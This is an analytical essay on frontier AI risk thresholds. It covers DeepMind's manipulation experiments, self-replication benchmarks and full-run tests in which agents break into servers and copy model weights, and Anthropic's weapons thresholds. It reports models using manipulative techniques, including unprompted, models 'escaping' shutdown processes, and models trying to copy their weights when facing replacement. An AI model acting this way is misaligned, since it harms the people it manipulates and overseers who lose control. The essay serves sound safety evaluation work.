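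Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often than 2.5 Pro but apparently did not persuade more people. Google concluded that the results were not near its alert thresholds, but did not give the numbers that would have counted as near. Outside testers also ran about 75,000 prompts on extremism and harm to democracy and found few openly harmful replies. This is evidence about the model's refusals more than about how persuasive it is.

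The comparison between the two models is weak evidence that they are equally persuasive. If 421 people talked to each model and about 30% of them changed their minds, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine percentage points. It would probably miss a five-point difference, which could be enough to decide an election.

Google DeepMind (2026) reported in a model card of 26 August that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached no tracked or critical level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google could not rule out various thresholds for this model, but this remark is too general to show where the model stands on manipulation. He also reports much higher evaluation awareness, meaning that the model more often recognises when someone is testing it. This could affect manipulation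 studies in particular, because a model that suspects an experiment may manipulate the participants less than it would manipulate a fraudster's victims.

### Nine experiments on 10,101 people

DeepMind's larger study is better evidence than the report on Gemini 3 Pro. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the same model in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects and three countries. They recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India, and randomly divided them into three roughly equal groups.

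One group talked to Gemini when it was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques to pursue a hidden goal. Another talked to Gemini when it had the same kind of goal but was given no such techniques and was told not to invent facts or deceive. The control group flipped over information cards that favoured one side. Each participant rated their position from 0 to 100, read the cards or exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, and then rated their position again.

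Participants then made choices that appeared to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (or its local equivalent) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their choice or ask to see an adviser. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could trade their bonus for a trial of one, or ask to consult a health adviser. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

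| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief grew stronger | Both AI groups beat the cards | Both beat the cards, more so with manipulative instructions | AI without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards |
| Belief crossed to the other side | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Only AI with manipulative instructions beat the cards |
| Petition or request for advice | Both beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
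| Money | No significant difference | Both beat the cards | No significant difference |

These results are hard to compare with a threshold that requires changes in both beliefs and behaviour. Gemini changed some beliefs in every subject, but it affected what participants did with their money only in finance. It may have done poorly in health because of its built-in caution on medical topics, since participants found it repetitive there, or because the cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. Success in one subject did not predict success in another. Results from India also differed from those in the UK and US on most comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. A company that tested only British volunteers on politics, as Google did for the Gemini 3 Pro report, would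 have missed these differences.

Akbulut and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in the AI group with the odds in the card group. An odds ratio alone does not show how many people changed. If 5% of the card group would donate, an odds ratio of 2 raises the share to 9.5%, or 4.5 extra people in every hundred. If 40% would donate, the same odds ratio raises the share to 57%, or 17 extra people. A threshold based on harm has to count the extra people, which requires knowing the rate without AI as well as the odds ratio.

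### True arguments and manipulative ones

Under the definition DeepMind uses, manipulation means getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can examine and reject. The main measure in the experiments counts everyone who changed their mind for whatever reason, so it does not show whether Gemini manipulated them or gave them good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the measure "persuasive efficacy".

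Several results suggest that much of the persuasion came from ordinary argument. In public policy, the model told to manipulate people did no better than the one told not to deceive them. In finance, talking to a chatbot may have helped people understand the two funds better than cards did, which would be a benefit if the advice were sound. Research outside DeepMind also suggests that ordinary argument matters. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports large experiments in which people discussed politics with chatbots. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the amount of factual content mattered more than model size or how far the messages were tailored to the person, and tailoring had only small effects. Other researchers have found larger effects from tailoring, perhaps because they defined it differently.

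Whether a model manipulates people or persuades them by argument may not much affect the amount of harm. A chatbot could persuade parents to refuse a vaccine by citing only true facts about rare side effects. But the distinction matters a great deal for safeguards. Training a model to avoid fear, guilt and false urgency would do little to stop it from persuading people with selected facts, and a model that refused to argue at all would be useless to teachers and doctors. Researchers could try to separate the two by showing participants afterwards what the model had left out. If participants kept their new opinion, the model probably persuaded them by argument.

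### Ability and tendency

DeepMind measured separately how often Gemini tried to manipulate. Another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and social pressure. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a goal. The second figure is more worrying for everyday use, because a business that tells a chatbot to sell something could get some manipulation without asking for it.

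Gemini was no more persuasive on policy when it gave more than three times as many manipulative replies. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with fewer changes of mind, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to sow doubt about a person's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Gemini may also have used fear mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped.

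Google bases its decision about the threshold mainly on a model's ability to manipulate, which is right for misuse. A fraudster who gets past a model's refusals can order it to manipulate people, so its behaviour under normal instructions offers little protection. A model's tendency to manipulate matters more when nobody is trying to cause harm, and it can also show how well a company has trained the model to refuse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus almost always tried to persuade when asked to on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and tried less often on plainly harmful ones. These results don't show whether anyone would have believed the models.

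### Comparison with skilled human persuaders

A one-sided set of cards is a poor stand-in for the world without generative AI, where a serious fraudster or campaign would employ people. Between them, studies by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) and Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) found that AI can be more persuasive than political consultants and than people with an incentive to succeed.

In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is closer to what Google's definition requires than a rating on a scale, because giving money is behaviour and canvassers are what a campaign would otherwise use. But the result is a ratio, so the absolute effect could still be small. If a canvasser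 got donations from one person in a hundred, an AI system three times as effective would get them from three.

Since AI is much cheaper per conversation, a fair comparison would give AI and humans the same budget rather than the same number of conversations. By that standard, AI could be well ahead even where it only matches humans in a debate.

### From a changed mind to harm at scale

An experiment measures what happens to people who have agreed to take part. For a political campaign, several further steps lie between that result and an outcome:

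people who switch = people reached × share who talk × share persuaded × share still persuaded at the vote × share the other side does not win back

In a hypothetical referendum with five million voters, one side is about to lose by 50.2% to 49.8%, a margin of 20,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. The losing side has a chatbot that persuades 4% of the people who have a full conversation with it.

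| Invented numbers | Stranger's chatbot | Same, but twice as persuasive | Through an assistant people already use |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Share who talk | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Share persuaded | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Share still persuaded at the vote | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Share not won back | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Voters who switch | 200 | 400 | 20,000 |
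| Change in the margin | 400 | 800 | 40,000 |

The same 4% effect is negligible in one case and reverses the result in another. Doubling the model's ability adds only 200 voters, but a trusted channel, a longer-lasting effect and no opponent together multiply the number by a hundred. A developer that measured only the share of people persuaded would give the chatbot the same rating in the first and last cases.

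The experiments give little information about the other factors. DeepMind recorded opinions immediately after the conversation and then told participants about the deception, so a later follow-up to test persistence would also have measured the effect of that explanation. OpenAI's GPT-4o voice study suggests that changes in opinion fade quickly, but neither that study nor DeepMind's five rounds of messages tested the repeated conversations that Google's definition allows for.

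Experiments most overstate the model's influence at the step where people must be willing to talk to it. Participants were paid and had to stay for at least five exchanges, while most people who get a message from an unknown political chatbot will delete it. Reach therefore depends on distribution. An AI company, or someone who gained control of its instructions to a popular assistant, already has an audience, while a hostile campaign has to find one.

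Accounting for counter-persuasion could raise or lower the estimate. Participants in DeepMind's policy study could not leave the browser window, so they could not look up the campaign group or ask a friend. Real voters can do both, and in an open campaign the other side can use chatbots too, which may cancel out much of the effect. Counter-persuasion is a weaker defence against fraud, because the victim often tells nobody and there is no opposing campaign. King (2026) announces in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that DeepMind will extend its work to audio, video and models that can take actions.

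Averages also don't show who changed or by how much. An average shift of one point on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by one point, which would hardly matter, or that one person in a hundred moved by all 100 points. If that person then handed over their savings, a fraud would have succeeded despite the small average. Studies of manipulation should therefore report the largest changes, and which people made them, alongside the average.

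DeepMind's experiments could work well as a rule-out test, one so much easier than the real harmful task that a model that fails it must be below the threshold. If Gemini could not beat a set of cards at persuading even a paid audience with no outside help, Google could reasonably conclude that it was not dangerously persuasive. Gemini now beats the cards in policy and finance, so judging whether it is below the threshold depends on the size of the effects and on Google's unpublished alert thresholds.

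To confidently place a model above the level, Google would need evidence that people who were free to leave changed both their opinions and their behaviour, that the change lasted for weeks, and that human persuaders with the same budget could not have achieved it. Some of that evidence can come only from monitoring after release. Google could publish its alert thresholds and the amount of harm it considers severe before the next model is ready.

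## Thresholds for self-replication

Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human supervision. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts a copy only if it includes the model's weights, the program built around them and the software that both need to run. The system does not have to build the computer. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a paper on whether such models could count as alive, argues that people often confuse replication with building oneself from scratch. A virus, for example, replicates by using the machinery of the cell it infects.

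A model needs four abilities to keep copies of itself running where its developer can't switch them off. The division below roughly follows the one in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Ability | What the model has to do | What could make it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining money and computing power | Earn or steal money and rent a server, or take over someone else's | A human accomplice who pays |
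| Obtaining the weights | Get a copy out of the developer's systems | Published weights, or an earlier theft |
| Running the copy | Install the model on the new machine and get it to respond | An accomplice with some technical skill |
| Persisting | Keep the copy running despite faults, detection and attempts to remove it | A server owner who never checks |

Self-replication does little harm by itself, but it would change two factors in the calculation for Larch, the invented fraud model. Each copy would add to the number of fraud attempts, and the developer's monitoring would miss all of those added attempts because the copies would run on other people's machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats two ways this could happen as separate threat models. A person could deliberately release the model, as people already release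 computer worms, or the model could start copying itself on its own initiative.

### METR's twelve tasks

The threshold began with a METR study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). In it, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a system's ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan fails. They worried that thousands or millions of copies running for years could do serious damage even with crude methods such as blackmail, and might also train better successors. Once a model can do this, testers can no longer put a reliable upper limit on the harm it could cause.

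The definition excludes stealing the weights so that the threshold would still be informative after a leak, when the model or a criminal would already have them. This was a good choice because it separates what a model can do from how well its developer guards it, so a developer can't claim its model is below the threshold merely because its security is strong.

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, which are models connected to tools that let them act on a computer. Three ran on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers gave each agent twelve tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to carrying out a phishing attack on a consenting student, and they intercepted any emails. When an agent refused, a human overseer changed its reply so that it carried on, because the researchers were measuring ability.

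The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs. The best agent finished four tasks: finding the password, making a phone call, listing the top news stories and looking up an election result. No agent completed the tasks closest to replication, such as setting up a language model on a rented server, although one got partway. The agents invented results, misread error messages and repeated failed steps in a loop. One agent, asked to make sure its own program would always restart, tried to stop it instead and would have shut itself down if the program had been real.

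Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks they considered easier than replicating in the real world, so failure on them could rule out the ability to self-replicate. They concluded that the four agents were far below the threshold, and the results support this.

They were much less confident about the next generation. Better tools or further training could improve an agent quickly. In a small example from their own results, the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and harmless rather than to replicate. They warned that their tests gave little assurance about models trained with 100 times the effective computing power, unless someone also tested those models partway through training. A model that passed all twelve tasks would no longer be clearly below the threshold, but it might still be some way from reaching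 it.

### From trigger to checkpoint at Anthropic

Anthropic's first framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), included a replication threshold. The policy committed the company to dealing with catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. Anthropic ties its safeguards to tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to Air and colleagues, autonomous replication was at first one of the abilities that would trigger the ASL-3 safeguards.

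After about a year, in October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", a level of ability that deserves attention but does not by itself require ASL-3. Anthropic then dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds in Version 3, in February 2026. By April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had moved its notes on the safety levels to an appendix, and most of the document covered risk reports, outside review and plans for future safeguards. OpenAI similarly moved self-replication to its research categories in 2025.

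Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives general reasons for the revision. The company wanted to apply what it had learned in the first year, and it had come to believe that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Proportionality best fits the change in how the policy treats replication. A model that can copy itself but can't do anything dangerous with the copies is a nuisance, and treating it like a model that helps to make weapons would be excessive. The safeguards may also not match the threat, because training a model to refuse criminals' requests does little to contain one that acts without being asked.

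Kinniment and colleagues had already made a good argument on the other side. A developer judges a model safe partly by assuming that it can limit who uses the model, monitor what they do and withdraw it if necessary. Replication undermines all of those assumptions, so it weakens the case for safety on every other threshold. Protecting the weights also works well against this threat, since a model can't copy itself elsewhere if its weights never leave the developer's servers. Anthropic could have kept replication as a trigger for security measures alone. A checkpoint is reasonable while models are far from the threshold, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to as models get closer.

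A month after Anthropic's revision, METR (2024) returned to the subject with a threat model it called "rogue replication," in which agents acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR described the problem as a sequence of events ending in harm, whereas the 2023 study had mainly listed abilities.

### RepliBench and its scores

In 2025, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, published a more detailed set of tests called RepliBench. It has 20 task families covering the four abilities in the table above. The tasks are simplified and include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

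That score measures "pass@10", the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 6.7% chance on each attempt has a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. Whether it is fair to allow ten attempts depends on the task. A model that fails to open an account can probably try another provider, but a model that sets off an alarm while copying files may not be able to try again.

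The institute later published a trend for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The five top-scoring models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to get a copy running on a new machine and keep access to it.

AI Security Institute researchers concluded that models were still unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The institute had also seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly judged that the systems of the time could not combine several abilities over long periods in real environments, as loss of control in general would require.

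### An average hides the weakest ability

A model that needs all four abilities can fail because of any one of them, and its average can be high even if it can't do one of the steps at all. Suppose three invented models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have the following chances of success.

| Invented success rates | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | 90% | 60% | 95% |
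| Weights | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| Running the copy | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| Persisting | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 71% |
| Product | 7% | 13% | 0% |

Multiplying the success rates of the four steps gives the chance of completing all of them, assuming one attempt at each and independent outcomes. For Alder, that chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%.

A developer that set its threshold at an average of 65% would put strong safeguards on Alder and Cedar and none on Birch. Yet Birch is nearly twice as likely as Alder to replicate, and Cedar can't do it at all. The average can also understate important improvements. If Alder's chance of persisting rose from 10% to 20%, its average would go up by only 2.5 points, but its chance of completing the sequence would double.

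If all four abilities in the institute's trend had risen evenly from 5% to 60%, the average would have gone up twelvefold and the product by a factor of more than 20,000, from about 0.0006% to 13%. With 95% on each of two early steps and 25% on each of two late ones, the average would still be 60%, but the product would be less than 6%. The same average can therefore correspond to quite different levels of danger.

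So the product is the better basis for a tier, but a developer has to allow for several complications:

- Success at different steps may be linked. If the runs in which Birch gets money are also the runs in which it does everything else well, its true chance could be as high as 60%. It can't be higher than that, because no sequence can succeed more often than its weakest step.
- Retries help a great deal. With ten unnoticed attempts at every step, Alder's chance of completing the sequence rises from 7% to 65%, and Birch's to more than 99%. Cedar's stays at zero.
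- Someone may supply the missing ability. If an accomplice keeps Alder's copies running, the other three steps give it a 73% chance. Publishing a model's weights has a similar effect on the second step.

The product of the step probabilities also gives little warning. A model with a 30% chance at each step has less than a 1% chance of completing all four. At 60% per step, the chance is 13%, and at 90% it is 66%. A developer that watched only the product would see almost no change for several generations of models and then a steep rise. It would do better to base its early warning level on the weakest ability and the threshold on the whole sequence, counting any step an accomplice could handle as 100%. Testing the sequence in one unbroken run would be best, because that captures any links between the steps.

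### The claim that models had crossed a red line

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could replicate themselves from start to finish in a single run. In December 2024, they claimed that AI systems had already crossed a red line by doing so. Their follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), contrasts this approach with METR's, which tested related skills separately and never asked an agent to complete the whole process. Air and colleagues report the group's finding that Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model whose weights Alibaba has published, made a working copy of itself in 70% of attempts.

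Copying files in a prepared setting doesn't show that a model could survive outside it. The researchers had given the model direct access to the machine where it was to put the copy, so it didn't have to earn money, pass an identity check or break into anything. Of the four abilities, the 70% is mainly evidence about the third, running the copy. A model could score 100% on that step and still be unable to get a server by itself.

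The objection defeats the claim that AI had escaped or could easily do so, but the experiment still has value. An unbroken run is more convincing than separate scores, even when it covers only part of the sequence. The result also shows that the third step, installation, was no longer much of an obstacle for a model anyone could download, so a threshold that relied on models failing at it would have been out of date by then.

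Much of the disagreement is over what "red line" means. The Fudan group had a fair case that models had crossed it, if it means an AI system making a working copy of itself without human help. But a red line that is supposed to stop development or release needs to mark a level of danger, and a supervised copy on a laboratory machine is far below that level.

### Shanghai's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute in the same city, uses red lines in that second sense. For each risk, its framework sets a red line, which is an outcome the lab considers intolerable, and a yellow line, which is an early warning based on a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. Researchers develop the scenarios by considering the environment the model operates in, the source of the threat and the abilities the model would need.

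The lines create three zones. Developers may release a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, developers must suspend its development, its release or both until they have reduced the risk.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab reported on 18 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It found that none had crossed a red line for any risk. Seven months earlier, the Fudan group had said that models had crossed one for self-replication. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but several reasoning models were in the yellow zone. For persuasion, most were in the yellow zone because they were effective at influencing people.

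The lab has set numerical thresholds for some of its yellow lines. In its deception tests, a model falls below the line if it scores less than 0.4 on a safety scale from 0 to 1. The lab has no such threshold for the red line on deception, which it would leave to expert judgement because it considers existing tests insufficiently realistic and comprehensive. That view is sensible, but it makes the line with the most serious consequences the least precise, so a developer could easily dispute the experts' judgement.

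The lab's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), contains a new self-replication experiment. Agents had to keep a service available on a group of computers while an automatic process kept shutting down parts of it. Copies added inside the existing service would not last, because the process would remove those too. The agent could solve the problem only by setting up a separate copy that the process did not affect, which Liu and colleagues call an escape.

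The results cover 21 model variants, with a model counted twice if it was tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

| Model | Made at least one copy | Escaped | Went above three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
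| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Eighteen of the 21 variants made a copy at least once, but only seven ever escaped. Six variants made a copy in every run, and three of those never escaped. A threshold based on making a copy would have ranked Mistral Small above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Claude was far better at keeping itself running. The same gap between copying and surviving weakened the Fudan claim, but this experiment measured both.

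The word "escape" makes the result sound more alarming than it is. The agents already had permission to manage the computers, and a human administrator with the same instructions might well have set up a separate copy. The agents didn't need money, stolen weights or someone else's server. It is more worrying that Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely solved the problem but created more surplus copies than any other model. A system like that could use a great deal of computing power through incompetence, even if it couldn't evade anyone.

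The results also make the yellow-zone finding about reasoning models harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70% of runs without reasoning and 40% with it, and Liu and colleagues say that models with explicit reasoning also tended to be more restrained about copying themselves in their earlier experiment. The 2025 report grouped self-replication with deception when it described reasoning models as being in the yellow zone, so some of those models may have been there only for deception. The 2025 summary table gives a zone for almost every risk, but the 2026 table only describes the experiments, so it is harder to tell whether any model has changed zones.

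The 2026 update covers persuasion by newer models. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, the project's own summary, gives success rates from 82.2% to 98.8%. Any shift in the intended direction counts as a success, however small, and Liu and colleagues describe the new tests as language models persuading other language models. These scores are therefore much weaker evidence of how well models persuade people than Google DeepMind's experiments are.

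### A complete run in 2026

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published the most complete test of self-replication. Their agents had to break into a practice server, copy a model onto it and get that copy to answer requests. According to the paper, this was the first time an AI model had done all of this in one run and transferred its own full weights.

| Model | Runs refused | Success in the remaining runs |
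|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 33% |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4, and removed replication from its ASL-3 thresholds the same month. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs. The samples are small, so this result is compatible with a true success rate of about 65% to 90%, but even the low end is far above the result for Opus 4.

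The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B rather than themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. Their scores show how well they could carry out the other steps of self-replication if somebody leaked their weights, which is the situation METR designed its definition for. The Qwen models copied their own weights, which they did not need to steal because Alibaba has published them.

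Excluding refusals is right for measuring ability, and it makes a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs when refusals were excluded, but in only 7% of all runs. Refusals offer little protection in a model whose weights are published, because people can easily remove them, as the AI Security Institute found.

Air and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-122B show how much the average of the success rates for each stage can differ from their product. The model gained full control of the server in 64% of runs. It went on to locate the model files in 40% of those runs, and it produced a working copy in 75% of the runs that got that far. The average of the three rates is 60%, but their product is 19%, which matches the overall success rate that Air and colleagues measured. Most of the runs that failed after the break-in failed at the handover from the agent that broke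 in to a second agent responsible for copying. Testing each skill separately could easily have missed this problem.

The copies could also copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction. In a larger set of runs, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts on the second server and 6% on the third.

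These percentages give a rough test of whether a population of copies would grow, which requires each copy to produce more than one successor, on average, before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 9%, a copy would need about 11 attempts to replace itself. At 6% it would need about 17, and at 81% only one or two. The number of attempts a copy gets depends on how quickly people find and remove it, so better defences could keep the same model below the threshold.

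The experiment gives no information about removal, and the conditions were favourable to the models. Each server had one fairly easy weakness, no defences, and a processor large enough to run the model, which most web servers lack. The agents were also told to replicate. Air and colleagues distinguish this ability from a model's tendency to use it, and the evidence on that tendency is mixed. They cite one study in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when their work came under pressure, and another in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. Both studies created the pressure deliberately, so their results are compatible with the AI Security Institute's finding that no model had yet tried to replicate spontaneously.

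On this evidence, Opus 4.6 and the better Qwen models can do more than passing the twelve METR tasks or averaging 60% on RepliBench would establish, but nobody has shown that they could survive against defenders who are looking for them. That is enough to justify an early warning level, which should first lead to stronger protection of weights. Companies that publish their weights cannot withdraw a model or strengthen its safeguards after release, so they have to decide before releasing the next version whether it might cross the threshold.

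## Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research

Anthropic removed self-replication from its thresholds in February 2026 but kept two others, one for help with biological and chemical weapons and one for AI that speeds up AI research. In both areas, Anthropic had relied on tests that its models could not pass, and it had to decide what the results meant once the models began to pass them.

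### Stronger safeguards without a clear result

As with METR's replication tasks, a low score on a biology test could show that a model was below the threshold, but a high score could not show that it was above it. By May 2025, the scores were no longer low enough to show that Anthropic's best model was below the threshold. Anthropic later wrote that at that point it could not confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. It therefore released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which included better protection of the model's weights against theft by non-state groups and measures to stop the model from assisting with weapons.

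Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed these safeguards. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required them if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, likewise said of the risk that "we can't rule it out".

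The same rule would have required safeguards for Larch, the invented fraud model, because the top of its measured range was right at the threshold. The rule makes sense because missing filters could contribute to a mass killing, which is far worse than getting in the way of some honest biologists with unnecessary ones. It is only practical if the safeguards are ready in time. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started work on them for that reason, although its previous model did not need them.

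In the same month, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the May 2025 policy contained no public definition of ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

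### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Models were by then outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether this ability helped beginners in a real laboratory. Most earlier studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer, or were very short.

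The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Both groups worked on laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole process, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

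These percentages are about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher. In relative terms, the interval runs from less than a quarter of the internet group's success rate to almost three times that rate.

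| Possible true effect of AI on a 6.6% success rate | Does the trial exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Raises it to 50% | Yes |
| Raises it to 20% | Yes |
| Doubles it to about 13% | No, but only just |
| Leaves it unchanged | No |
| Halves it | No |

The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners, or even one in five, into capable virologists, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 22%. A much smaller effect could still matter, since even doubling the success rate would double the expected harm. Hong and colleagues also found hints of a benefit in the separate tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five, and its estimated success rate on a typical task, from a pooled analysis, was about 1.4 times that of the internet group, with a range from 0.74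 to 2.62.

The gap between the question sets and the trial probably has several causes. A beginner may not know what to ask, may not recognise a wrong answer, or may understand the instructions but still contaminate the sample. Anthropic's threshold also covers people with science degrees, who might benefit more from a model than beginners would. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

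Before anyone had run such a trial, Anthropic had to decide whether to switch on the safeguards, and a doubling of the risk would have justified the filters, so the result doesn't show that the decision was wrong. The trial shows how badly a developer could overestimate uplift if it treated a high score on written questions as proof of it.

### Known weapons and new ones

"Cannot rule out" is less useful for later models, because it will also apply to every stronger model. Anthropic now has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes as follows.

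| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | A known one that could cause catastrophic damage | A new one that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more |
| User | Someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model provides | Significant help with making or obtaining the weapon and using it | A working substitute for one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit |
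| Anthropic's own plan | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to governments on detection and response |

Anthropic also makes recommendations for the whole industry at each level. It thinks developers with a model at CB-2 would probably need security at about level 4 on RAND's scale, enough to withstand well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard itself. Anthropic could therefore have a CB-2 model and follow its own plan while falling short of what it considers adequate for the industry.

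Version 3.3 of the policy, released in May 2026, made CB-2 harder to reach. Previously, a model could qualify by significantly helping a capable team, but now it has to replace the rare specialist. Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the change a weakening and argued that a shortage of top specialists is only one of many barriers that together protect the public.

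A calculation supports him. Suppose a team must get through three difficult steps and has a 20% chance at each, or 0.8% overall. A model that raises each chance to 40% would raise the overall chance to 6.4%, eight times as high, without replacing a specialist at any step. But almost any good scientific assistant gives "significant help" to a team of biologists, so the old wording might have covered models that were merely useful. Anthropic could have solved this by saying how much help counts as significant, but instead it limited the threshold to one kind of help.

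### Biology findings in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic has placed each of its leading models since July 2026 at CB-1 but below CB-2. It did so for Claude Opus 5 in July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty" in September. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users can use Mythos, the less restricted version.

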